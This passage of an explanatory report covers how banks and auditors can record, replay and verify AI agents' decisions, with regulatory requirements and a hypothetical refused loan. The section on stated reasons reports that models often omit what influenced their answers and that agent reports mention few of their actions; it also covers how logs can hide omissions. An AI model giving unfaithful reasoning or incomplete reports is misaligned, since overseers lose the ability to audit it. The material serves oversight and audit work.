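The agent's explanation may also influence the gate. In one referral case, the multiple-choice gate allowed 18 of 20 late requests when the input included the agent's reasoning, and 1 of 20 when Khatchadourian removed it. Removing the reasoning also shortened the input, which may have contributed to the drop. The written-judgment gate blocked all 40 late requests.

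A model is still unnecessary for comparing a date with a deadline, because ordinary code can do that correctly every time if it is given the right date. A bank can put such rules in code and reserve a model, or a person, for questions such as whether an invoice describes a plausible purchase for a bakery.

### Whether a fixed workflow is still an agent

If code chooses every next step, critics can fairly object that the vendor has built an ordinary program with a language model inside it, and has made it deterministic by removing the autonomy the vendor advertises. A fixed workflow also cannot respond to findings its designers did not plan for. If the trading company changed its name last month, an autonomous agent might search the company register, but a fixed workflow would do so only if it included that step.

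The usual reply is that firms do not need more autonomy than this. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had put agents to work and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the teams used predefined workflows. One team's agent, which seeks insurers' approval for medical treatment, always checks coverage first, then medical necessity, then risks, but chooses how to do each check. Of the surveyed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams said they deliberately restricted their agents to keep them reliable.

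Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks. Newer models can work unaided for much longer. The survey shows that firms find limited autonomy useful, but it did not test whether an outsider could audit the results.

Limited autonomy also requires human work, which a bank will miss if it counts only the time its agent saves. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) reports that when the banking-software company Zafin used its own agent system to develop software, people intervened an average of 2.9 times per request to steer, clarify or review.

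A bank can also combine the two approaches. For the bakery's alert, code could always fetch the customer's file and past transfers, check the sanctions list and retrieve the policy. The agent could then look up anything else with read-only tools, and a gate could keep the alert open until the file contained all the required evidence. Two runs might still reach different conclusions about whether the past transfers explain this one. The gate could confirm that the agent had received the transfers, but the bank is using the model to judge them.

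## Records from which a run can be reconstructed

If the bank runs its agent again on the bakery's alert, the model may evaluate the past transfers differently, and then the new run won't show what happened in the original one. The bank can avoid this with log replay. It stores everything the model and the tools returned during the original run, and later feeds those responses to the same program, which then goes through the same steps. Replay never calls the model, so it works even after the provider has withdrawn it.

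### How log replay works

What the program around the model does next depends only on its current state and on the next response it receives from outside:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, rₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the program's state after t responses, rₜ₊₁ is the next response, and f is the program's code. A response can be a model output, a tool result, a clock reading or a random number. If f is deterministic, the same starting state and responses always produce the same run, even if the model's outputs were unpredictable when they were first generated.

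A replay of the bakery's alert goes as follows:

1. The bank starts the same version of the agent's program with the stored alert and instructions.
2. The program prepares its first request to the model. The replay software intercepts the request, checks that it matches the recorded one, and returns the stored output, which is a call for the bakery's past transfers.
3. The program makes that call, and the software returns the stored list of transfers without contacting the bank's database.
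4. Whenever the program reads the clock or draws a random number, it receives the recorded value.
5. The run continues until the stored output closes the alert. The software returns the recorded confirmation, so nothing changes in the bank's live systems.
6. If a request differs from the recorded one, the replay stops and reports the difference.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) states the conditions for an exact replay. The code, configuration and starting data must be the same, and the program must be deterministic between responses. The log must contain every response and every scheduling decision that affects the run, and the software must check each request before answering it.

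Replaying a run tests the bank's own code as well, which an auditor can't do just by reading the log. Suppose a fault in the program cut the list of transfers to the first ten before passing it to the model. The log would still contain the database's full list. A replay would rebuild the input that the model actually received, and the auditor could see that the eleventh transfer was missing.

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that records an agent's web traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the network. During a replay, the proxy answers from the recording and blocks all outside connections. Mudasiru reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays of five workloads, and the median step took 98.3% less time because the replay did not have to wait for a model. Agrepl's documentation describes replay as "a lookup, not a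 re-execution", so perfect fidelity mainly shows that the lookup works.

Recording takes little time or storage. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) measured 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes for each recorded call, although a bank's documents would take more space than their small test cases. Twenty replays of each case were identical, but the original runs used simulated models.

Chronicle can also run one part of an old case with new code and take the rest from the log. In one test case, an agent received a request for a trade of about $1,000 and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul replayed the model's faulty instruction against a trading tool with a new limit, and the tool blocked the sale. A bank could use this method to check whether a new gate would have stopped an old mistake. The method gave the expected result in all six cases, though the researchers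 wrote the cases, the fixes and the tests together.

### What a recording can miss

Replay fails if something reaches the agent without passing through the recorder. Developers using Chronicle mark the calls it should record, and any call they forget to mark runs live during replay. A tool that reads a clock or a database internally causes a similar problem.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that forbids its components to read the clock or draw random numbers directly. Violations are detected only in a strict replay, not during the original run. A strict replay compares the new sequence of events with the original and stops at the first difference. In the default replay mode, a request that matches nothing in the log goes to the live model. This could mix new model outputs into the replay of an old decision, so an auditor should ask for a strict replay.

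Recordings can be incomplete in practice. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports that the system made no live model calls in any of ten replay scenarios, but only two of ten workloads with tools ran to the end, because the system did not yet supply the recorded tool results. Its logs contained every expected model call but, on average, only 65% of the types of evidence each scenario should have left. A later paper on the same system, *NovaFabric* (2026), describes a replay mode that supplies both model and tool results.

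According to *Proof of Execution* (2026), even a complete replay shows only that the run is consistent with its recorded context. If the sanctions service wrongly returned "no match" for the bakery's recipient, the replay will return "no match" too.

### A sample log

The table uses invented values to show what a bank might store for the bakery's alert. To keep the log to four tool calls, the example includes the customer's file in the first request to the model.

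| Entry | Field | Stored value | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Authority | Triage agent 2 may close alerts up to €10,000; approved by the head of financial crime | Who allowed the agent to do this? |
| Start | Versions | Model requested, model reported by the provider, instructions, program | Which system made the decision? |
| 1. Past transfers | Arguments | The bakery's account, last 12 months | What did the agent look for? |
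| 1. Past transfers | Result | Eleven payments to the same company, €8,900 to €9,800 | What evidence did it have? |
| 2. Sanctions check | Arguments | The recipient's name as the agent spelled it | Did it check the right company? |
| 2. Sanctions check | Result | No match; list of 7 October 2026 | Was the check up to date? |
| 3. Policy search | Result | Policy version 12, clause 4.2 | Which rule applied? |
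| 4. Close alert | Model output | "Close: consistent with past orders" | What did it decide, and what reason did it give? |
| 4. Close alert | Gate verdict | Allowed; all required evidence present | Did the action pass the bank's checks? |
| All | Complete model input | The full text of each request | What did the model receive before each step? |
| All | Clock reading | Time of the call and of the result | In what order did things happen? |

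*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar list of required fields, including the human who authorised the agent and the outcome of the policy check. The paper emphasises writing each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end.

A record can easily omit the versions of the data and models used. If the bank does not store the date of the sanctions list, an auditor who opens the file in April cannot tell whether "no match" was correct in October. The record needs separate fields for the requested model and the reported model because, as *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) notes, one model name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

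### Finding every decision that used a faulty document

If the bank discovers that version 12 of its policy contained the wrong list of high-risk countries, it has to find every decision that relied on that version. This is easier if each log entry also records which earlier entries it depended on. In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent system researched three companies and left 671 log entries, including 103 model calls. A reader can trace each claim in the final memos to the model request that produced it and to its source document.

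Searching such links can be fast. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested a query that finds everything affected by a given item, up to five links away. In a graph with ten million links, 99% of queries took less than 0.05 seconds.

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, use these dependencies to control the work itself, an approach they call execution lineage. The designer divides the work into steps and declares which earlier results each step may read. The system then computes an identity for every step v:

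kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ})

Here σᵥ is the definition of the step, xᵥ is its inputs, the kᵤ are the identities of the steps it directly depends on, and h is a hash function. A new version of the policy changes the identity of the step that reads it, and therefore of every later step that depends on it. If a step's identity stays the same, the system reuses the stored result without calling the model.

Rosen and Rosen tested this on a memo about expanding a health system's remote consultations, written by GPT-5.2. In one test they added information about staff recruitment, which should not have affected the memo. The execution-lineage system left the memo unchanged in all three runs. An ordinary agent rewrote it every time, adding recruitment material in two of the three runs. When they told the agent what had changed, it added such material in all three.

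In the other test, they changed an intermediate document to require a budget-neutral first year. All the systems put this condition in the final memo, but only execution lineage kept the memo fully consistent with the intermediate documents. It took 74 seconds, compared with 31 and 39 for the two versions of the ordinary agent.

The comparison favoured execution lineage because only that system received the list of dependencies. The study covers just two changes, with three runs each, and both researchers work for ThruWire, a company named on the paper. The method also requires the list of dependencies to be correct. If a designer forgets to declare that closing an alert depends on the country list, the system will keep reusing an old decision after the country list has changed.

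### How a hash chain reveals a later change

A log is weak evidence if the bank's own staff can edit it. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry affects all the later hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports that a draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, defines a common format for hash-chained agent logs.

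Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand, but a much weaker function is enough to show the principle. It multiplies the previous code by 37, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 997, and keeps the remainder as the new code. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code.

Suppose the sanctions check found one possible match and the agent closed the alert anyway. Later, an employee changes the 1 to a 0.

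| Entry | Original number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount of the transfer | 9,500 | 527 | 527 |
| 2. Possible sanctions matches | 1 | 557 | 556 |
| 3. Decision (2 means "close") | 2 | 671 | 634 |

If the employee changes only the number, the stored code 557 no longer fits entry 2. If she also replaces that code with 556, the stored code 671 no longer fits entry 3. To make the chain valid again, she has to recalculate every later code, and then only someone who kept a copy of the original 671 can detect the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore lets operators store the latest hash in a separate system where it can't be changed.

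The employee could also delete entry 3. The remaining chain would end at 557 and still be valid, because the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that detecting this requires an outside copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. If the bank keeps those copies, the auditor still has to trust the bank. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log the operator controls.

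A hash chain protects only the records added to it. If the agent sends a payment and the program never logs it, the chain is still valid. The chain also preserves false values. Khatchadourian's early records listed a temperature of zero for requests that had never included a temperature, and hashing those records would have preserved the mistake. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that NovaFabric rejected all three types of tampering tested, but concedes that anyone with the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will catch.

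### The deleted-call test

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested whether comparing repeated runs reveals missing entries. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, each handled eight invented accounting cases three times, for 48 runs in total. In four cases, the agent had to look up a ledger value, a statement value and a tolerance. The instructions for the other four already contained these values, so the agent needed no tools. Each model's three runs of a case agreed on the decision and the full path.

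Khatchadourian then made two damaged copies of every record, one without the first tool call and one without any tool calls. Agreement remained perfect in both sets. If three records all list the calls A, B and C, deleting A leaves three records that all list B and C, and deleting every call leaves three identical empty lists. A format check also accepted every damaged copy.

| Check | Unchanged records flagged | First call deleted | All calls deleted |
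|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| List of required tools | 0 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Comparison with a second record | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

A list of required tools revealed the omissions only when the agent had to use those tools. The second record, which revealed every omission, came from the dispatcher, the part of the program that carries out tool calls. The dispatcher noted each completed call before another part of the program assembled the main log.

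Khatchadourian deleted the calls deliberately, so the experiment shows that this kind of omission is possible but not how often it occurs. Both records came from the same running program, so the same call can be missing from both if the program crashes or a developer adds a tool that bypasses the dispatcher. Someone who takes control of the program could falsify both records.

The second record should therefore come from a system that the agent cannot change. The sanctions service can keep its own list of queries, and the payment system its own list of transfers. An auditor can compare these with the agent's log and ask about any payment that appears in only one of them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log. A hash chain over the agent program's own log detected none, while a log kept outside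 that program detected all 28.

The same paper points out that a claim about an agent is easier to disprove than to prove. One authentic record of a forbidden payment, together with a complete list of the agent's permissions, shows that the agent exceeded its authority. But thousands of valid entries for permitted payments cannot show that it stayed within its authority, because a forbidden payment may be missing from the log. An outside record helps only with the actions it covers. The sanctions service's record would not include a payment, and it would confirm the service's answer even if that answer was based on an outdated list.

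### Why the model's stated reason is weak evidence

The sample log contains the reason "consistent with past orders". Many models also write a longer passage of reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text token by token, like any other output, and the text is not guaranteed to describe what determined the decision.

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They add a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a question and check whether the model mentions it. Models often changed their answer to follow the hint but left it out of their written reasoning. Tests in 2025 found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

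An agent's final report leaves out even more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs for 5,115 mostly long sessions (median 59 actions). On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions the agent took. An auditor who read only the report on the bakery's case might not learn whether the agent had checked the sanctions list.

An agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before it acts on them. If the agent writes that it will skip the sanctions check to save time, the bank should investigate. Such a sentence is much stronger evidence of a problem than its absence is evidence that nothing went wrong.

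An auditor can test the agent's stated reason by changing the evidence. In the bakery case, the auditor would replay the run up to the list of past transfers, replace the eleven payments with an empty list, and let the model continue live. If the agent still closes the alert, the past transfers probably did not determine its decision. Nakajima's system can branch a recorded run at any entry, which avoids paying again for the earlier model calls. The auditor would have to repeat the test several times with and without the payments, because the model's answers vary. The original model would also have to be available still.

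Khatchadourian warns that once the agent in such a test makes different tool calls, the stored results no longer cover them all, so the auditor needs a rule for unmatched calls.

### Full logs and privacy law

The more completely a bank logs its agent, the more personal data it stores. A year of the bakery's transfers includes its employees' wages and perhaps a payment to the owner's doctor. An agent resends the whole conversation with each request, so the list returned by the first tool call also appears in at least three later model inputs. Tools for sharing recordings, such as agrepl, which lets developers upload a run for colleagues to download, can spread the data further.

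The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, unless the law requires the organisation to keep it. A bank's legal duty to keep records may cover the evidence for closing an alert but not every irrelevant document the agent retrieved. The bank therefore needs a separate reason and time limit for each type of data in the log.

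One option is to remove sensitive data before storing an entry, as Chronicle does. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, a set of rules removed all 14 types of planted passwords and keys and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. A doctor's name in a payment reference is harder to detect because it lacks the recognisable format that passwords often have. Removing data also weakens the audit. If the log replaces the recipient's name with a placeholder, nobody can check whether the agent spelled it correctly in the sanctions search.

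*aiAuthZ* describes a way to erase data without breaking the hash chain. The system encrypts the sensitive content it stores and calculates the chain from the decisions and hashes of that content. When the retention period ends, it deletes the encrypted content, keeps the hashes and logs the erasure. The bank can still prove when the agent closed the alert, but nobody can examine the evidence or replay the run.

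The remaining hashes can still reveal personal data. Someone who has the hash of a nine-digit account number can hash all one billion possible numbers and look for the match, which takes an ordinary computer minutes at most. To prevent this, the bank can attach a long random number to each piece of data before hashing it, and delete that number when it erases the data.

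## What bank regulators and auditors require

A bank that has a complete log of the bakery's alert can reconstruct the original run without getting the same answer from the model a second time. Some people who write about bank agents assume that regulators want more than this. JurisTech bases accountability on reproducing an AI's actions on demand, and Khatchadourian's experiments assume that an examiner may ask to see an old decision run again. But the main American, Canadian, British, Indian and EU texts on models in banking do not require identical outputs from repeated runs, although the British and Indian texts ask for something close. (The European draft rules on making medicines do name deterministic models.)

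### American guidance on models

From 2011 to 2026, the main American text was SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It advised banks to validate a model by examining its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its outputs with what later happened. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and its limits, which is possible even if the model gives different outputs for the same input.

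On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the three parts of validation. It also advises banks to maintain an inventory of their models, name who is responsible for each stage of a model's life, and have independent experts challenge the model. The word "deterministic" appears once, in a sentence that excludes rule-based software from the definition of a model.

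A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover a fixed workflow's coded checks, which are deterministic rules, or its language model, which is generative. It still covers any conventional credit-scoring model the workflow uses. In the same month, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, which was the text closest to the bakery's case.

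Although SR 26-2 excludes agents, its footnote says that a bank's existing risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that general governance expectations still apply. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can act if poor risk management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. A vendor who cites SR 11-7 as a reason to buy a deterministic agent is relying on withdrawn guidance that never required one.

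### What OCC examiners look for in an agent

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework that helps examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI. The US government now calls such AI "super intelligence". The framework imposes no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it shows what an examiner may ask about.

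The framework treats variation as a normal property of these systems. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), validating a system once may not be enough under the framework if the system's outputs are nondeterministic or its provider changes the model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to a system's non-determinism, and set monitoring thresholds according to how much variation they expect. This implies that the OCC does not require every run to match.

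Examiners can sort an agent into one of four illustrative risk tiers based on seven factors: the consequences of its decisions, whether they are reversible, their effect on customers or finances, the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, whether its results can be explained, and where the system came from. Repeatability is not one of the factors. According to OCC (2026), a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The simple agent might well be fully deterministic.

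Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, while decisions on money-laundering alerts and help with loan underwriting are in the second. It adds that examiners may treat an agent's action outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even if the action looks reasonable. If the bakery's agent may close alerts of up to €10,000 but closes one of €12,000, the bank would have to explain the breach even if a human analyst agreed that the payment was harmless and a rerun closed the alert again.

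To detect such a breach, the bank needs a log it can compare with the agent's permissions. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework's considerations include records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions. Replaying the log reconstructs those actions directly. Crowell & Moring say that when a person approves the agent's actions, the approval must be more than "a nominal click".

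Examiners were asking similar questions before the framework appeared. In October 2026, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, a Reuters story in the Khaleej Times, described questions from all three federal banking agencies. The agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can track and audit agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. The story does not mention a request to repeat a decision, though it relies on unnamed sources and may be incomplete.

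### Canada, the United Kingdom and India

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), includes AI in its general rules for models, *Guideline E-23* (2025), which take effect on 1 May 2027. The law firm DWW notes that the old version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, while the new one covers anything that "processes input data to generate results". An agent that closes alerts fits that description. OSFI expects banks to keep an inventory of models, rate their risks and assign people to own, review and approve them. OSFI's *Backgrounder* states that the guideline does not prohibit any particular modelling approach, so it does not ban models whose outputs vary.

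In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it could cover an agent. The Authority also asks banks to consider similar controls for important deterministic rules, which the American guidance leaves out. A senior manager must take overall responsibility for managing the bank's model risk.

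Under SS1/23, banks should document a model's development well enough for an independent expert to replicate its estimates and results. A bank that rents a model from a provider would struggle to do this in full. But this reproducibility standard does not require a live agent to write the same case note twice. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones.

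India's draft comes closest to asking for consistent outputs. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) has three relevant provisions:

- Deployment: a bank should ensure that outputs are "replicated and stable in production environment".
- Variation: similar inputs should not produce "excessive or unexplained variation".
- Documentation: records of AI models should make them traceable, reproducible and auditable.

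The first provision appears among the rules for putting a model into service, so it probably means that the model should perform in the live system as it did in testing. The second is stricter than a demand for determinism in one way, because it also covers similar inputs. A bitwise deterministic agent could repeat every answer exactly and still treat two nearly identical customers differently. The second provision is also looser in another way, because it permits moderate, explained variation. The draft suggests managing the remaining variation with confidence scores and probabilities. A bank that uses GPT-6 Astra cannot obtain token probabilities, so it would need another measure, such as the share of repeated runs that agree.

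The draft makes a bank accountable for the results of every model it uses, including rented ones. Contracts with providers should give both the bank and its supervisor audit rights, and the bank should log every version change. Public comments closed on 24 July 2026, and the final text may differ.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law and classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. This category excludes loans to companies and software for detecting financial fraud. Fines for breaching most duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

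The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds a loan agent around a rented language model is likely to be both. Four articles determine what it must record and who must supervise the agent:

- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help the bank identify risks and major modifications and monitor the system in use.
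- Article 14: a person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The system's design must also help that person resist the tendency to trust a machine too much.
- Article 19: the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if other laws require it.
- Article 26: the deployer has the same duty to keep logs for six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

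For banks, Articles 19 and 26 make the logs part of the records they already keep under financial law, so keeping them for six months will often not be enough. Article 12 lists in detail what a log must contain only for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and specifies little for other systems. A bank could satisfy a narrow reading of the article by recording the time and outcome of each loan decision, and still be unable to replay the run that produced a decision.

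Article 15 of the Act comes closest to requiring determinism, because it says high-risk systems must perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and security. This applies to the level of performance, so an agent that is right in 96% of cases every month could meet the standard even if it gets different cases wrong each month. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

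| Text | Same output from repeated runs | Records | Reasons for the customer | Validation | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011, withdrawn) | No | Model documentation | No | Yes | Assigned roles |
| SR 26-2 (excludes agents) | No | Inventory and documentation | No | Yes | Named for each stage |
| OCC framework (not binding) | No; variation expected | Enough to reconstruct significant actions | Only under existing law | Repeated testing | Accountable executives |
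| OSFI E-23 | No | Inventory and documentation | No | Yes | Owner, reviewer and approver |
| UK SS1/23 | An expert should be able to replicate results | Model documentation | No | Independent | A senior manager |
| India's draft | Limits on unexplained variation | Change log and documentation | No | Independent | Model owner; the bank is accountable |
| EU AI Act | Consistent performance | Automatic logs | Explanation on request | Required before use | Trained people with authority |

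### What a financial audit tests

A bank's financial auditor has a different task from its supervisor's. For a company listed in the United States, the auditor checks whether the accounts are materially correct and, at larger companies, whether internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are steps that prevent or detect errors in the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these audits.

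Suppose an agent compares payments in the bank's loan ledger with the payment system every night, and must escalate any difference of $10 or more. The PCAOB's standards do not contain a special procedure for agents, but an auditor could apply the existing ones as follows:

1. Completeness: she obtains the list of the year's comparisons and checks it against the payment system's own records. The standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, requires her to test whether information that the company produces is accurate and complete.
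2. Design: she reads the agent's instructions and permissions and considers whether the control would catch a serious error if it worked as intended.
3. Changes: she lists every change to the model, its instructions and its tools during the year, and checks who tested and approved each one.
4. Sample: she selects comparisons from before and after each important change.
5. Re-performance: she compares the original ledger and payment records herself, then checks whether the agent reached the right result.
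6. Errors: she investigates every wrong decision and judges whether the control was still reliable enough.

In the fifth step, the auditor does the agent's task independently rather than re-executing the agent. A second run could repeat the same mistake, as one of Khatchadourian's small models did on this rule.

Under AS 2201, the standard for auditing internal controls, re-performing a control gives stronger evidence than asking staff, watching them or inspecting documents. The standard also allows for an individual control to be effective without working perfectly every time, which is hard to reconcile with a general demand for identical outputs. However, under AS 2201 the auditor should consider whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do so. An AI agent has no professional competence in the usual sense, so the auditor would have to look at its test results,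 its permissions and the employee who supervises it.

Determinism could save the auditor some work. AS 2201 allows benchmarking for fully automated controls. An auditor who tested a program in an earlier year may not need to repeat the test if she can establish that nobody has changed the program and that the controls over changes still work. An ordinary program that escalates differences of $10 or more will, if unchanged, apply the same comparison to next year's payments.

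An agent that chooses its words and tool calls anew each night does not provide that assurance. Even a bitwise deterministic model is unlikely to provide it. The model will repeat its answer if given last year's input again, but next year's payments will be new inputs. The auditor cannot tell from the code how the model will handle them, so she would still need to test a sample.

The standard on sampling, AS 2315, leaves the sample size to the auditor's judgment. If the agent made errors in 5% of all comparisons, a random sample of 45 would contain no errors about 10% of the time (0.95⁴⁵). An auditor who finds no errors in 45 comparisons can be about 90% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If the provider replaced the model in July, she would need a separate sample for each half of the year to have the same confidence about each model. This is harder with a rented model because the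 bank cannot see all of the provider's changes. The auditor might use a report from the provider's own auditor, but only if it covers changes to the model.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a freelance translator asks an American national bank for a $15,000 personal loan. The bank receives her complete application on 1 October 2026. Its AI agent fetches her credit report, a year of her income records and the lending policy. Ordinary code calculates that her debt payments take 38% of her income, below the bank's limit of 43%. The model then has to assess whether her income is steady enough, and on 7 October it refuses the loan.

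Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the bank must notify her within 30 days of receiving the complete application, so by 31 October. It must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can request them. Reasons such as "internal policy" or a failure to reach the required score are not specific enough, but "temporary or irregular employment" would be, if true. Because the bank used her credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used.

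The official commentary on Regulation B says that the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the bank actually considered. This is the hardest requirement for an agent, because the model's stated reason may not be what determined its decision. The bank could test the reason by changing the evidence, as in the bakery's case. Here it would replace the translator's irregular income with a steady salary of the same total. Or it could have the model answer only one defined question, such as whether her income meets a written test of stability, and have code make the decision from the answer. The second approach gives the bank better grounds for the notice, because the bank knows which answer caused the refusal.

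Suppose an examiner asks about the case in April 2027, and the bank reruns the stored application ten times. Six runs refuse the loan because of irregular income, one refuses it because of a short credit history, and three approve it. These differences do not make the original refusal unlawful under Regulation B, because its rules on reasons concern the decision the bank actually made. Only the original record can show what happened in that run.

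If the bank's policy clearly requires a refusal, the three approvals in the ten runs broke it. If the policy clearly requires an approval, the translator was wrongly refused. If the policy allows either, the bank has left the choice to a process whose result varies from run to run, and a loan officer should decide such cases.

The refusal for a short credit history raises a different problem, because it casts doubt on whether the notice gave the real reason.

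Regulation B has long allowed human judgment in lending. It distinguishes statistically derived scoring systems from judgmental ones, and a general-purpose language model that evaluates an application probably counts as judgmental. For judgmental systems, the commentary refers to the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", and it was not written for decisions made without such a person. A bank that leaves the refusal entirely to an agent therefore takes on legal uncertainty, which it could avoid by having an officer review the file.

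The bank must keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months after notifying her. If it sends the notice on 7 October 2026, the period ends on 7 November 2028. Applicants can generally sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for five years, so a bank that deletes the evidence as soon as the 25 months end could be unable to defend itself. Retention periods for other records vary widely. In the bakery's case, for example, European anti-money-laundering rules apply.

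| Rule | What must be kept | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months after the notice; 12 for most business loans |
| US Bank Secrecy Act | Required records, including suspicious-activity reports and supporting documents | 5 years |
| EU anti-money-laundering rules | Customer checks and transaction records | 5 years after the customer relationship ends |
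| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems | 6 months, or longer under other law |
| India's draft | Inventory entry and documentation of a retired model | 10 years after retirement |
| PCAOB standard AS 1215 | The auditor's own working papers | 7 years |

None of these periods requires the bank to keep the model running, and a rented model may become unavailable before even the 25 months for the translator's loan end. AS 1215 applies a similar principle to auditors, whose papers must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and who did the work.

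### When inconsistency breaks the law

In lending, inconsistent treatment can itself be evidence of a violation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, age, religion and marital status. A lender can be liable for disparate treatment, treating similar applicants differently on a prohibited ground, even without evidence of conscious prejudice. American examiners look for it by comparing the files of refused applicants from one group with those of applicants from another group who had similar or weaker qualifications but got a loan.

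An agent whose decisions vary at random will sometimes treat equally qualified applicants differently. Suppose it approves 70% of borderline applicants, whether they are men or women, and an examiner looks at 100 pairs of such applicants, each a man and a woman with the same qualifications. On average, the agent will refuse the woman and approve the man in 21 pairs (0.3 × 0.7), and do the reverse in another 21. Men and women are approved at the same overall rate, but each woman in the first 21 pairs can point to an equally qualified man who got the loan.

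The bank could reply that chance explains the difference. It would need enough records to show that the reversals were equally common and that the agent did not respond to sex or to something closely related to it, such as a gap in employment for maternity leave. It could not show this if it had kept only the final decisions. Even a successful defence would be awkward, because the bank would have to explain to a court why it let chance decide who got credit.

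Repeatability would remove random differences between decisions on identical files, but not a consistent bias, such as marking down every maternity gap. Two applicants' files are also never quite identical, so a small difference in wording could still change the result. A bank can test for this by changing details that should not matter, such as the applicant's name, and checking whether the decisions change.

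Reruns create a further risk. If a loan officer can rerun a refused application, a borderline applicant's chance of approval rises from 70% to 91%. An officer who does this only for customers she finds sympathetic may help one group more than another, even if the agent treats both alike. A bank that permits reruns therefore needs a written rule for when to use them and a log of every attempt, including refusals.

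## Whether clinical models give the same patient the same answer

A borrower whom a bank refuses by chance can apply to another lender, but a patient whom a triage tool wrongly tells to stay at home may not get a second chance. Medical researchers have therefore begun to give a model the same case several times to see whether its answer changes, though most of these tests only ask the model questions and don't test agents that can act.

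### Three tests with repeated questions

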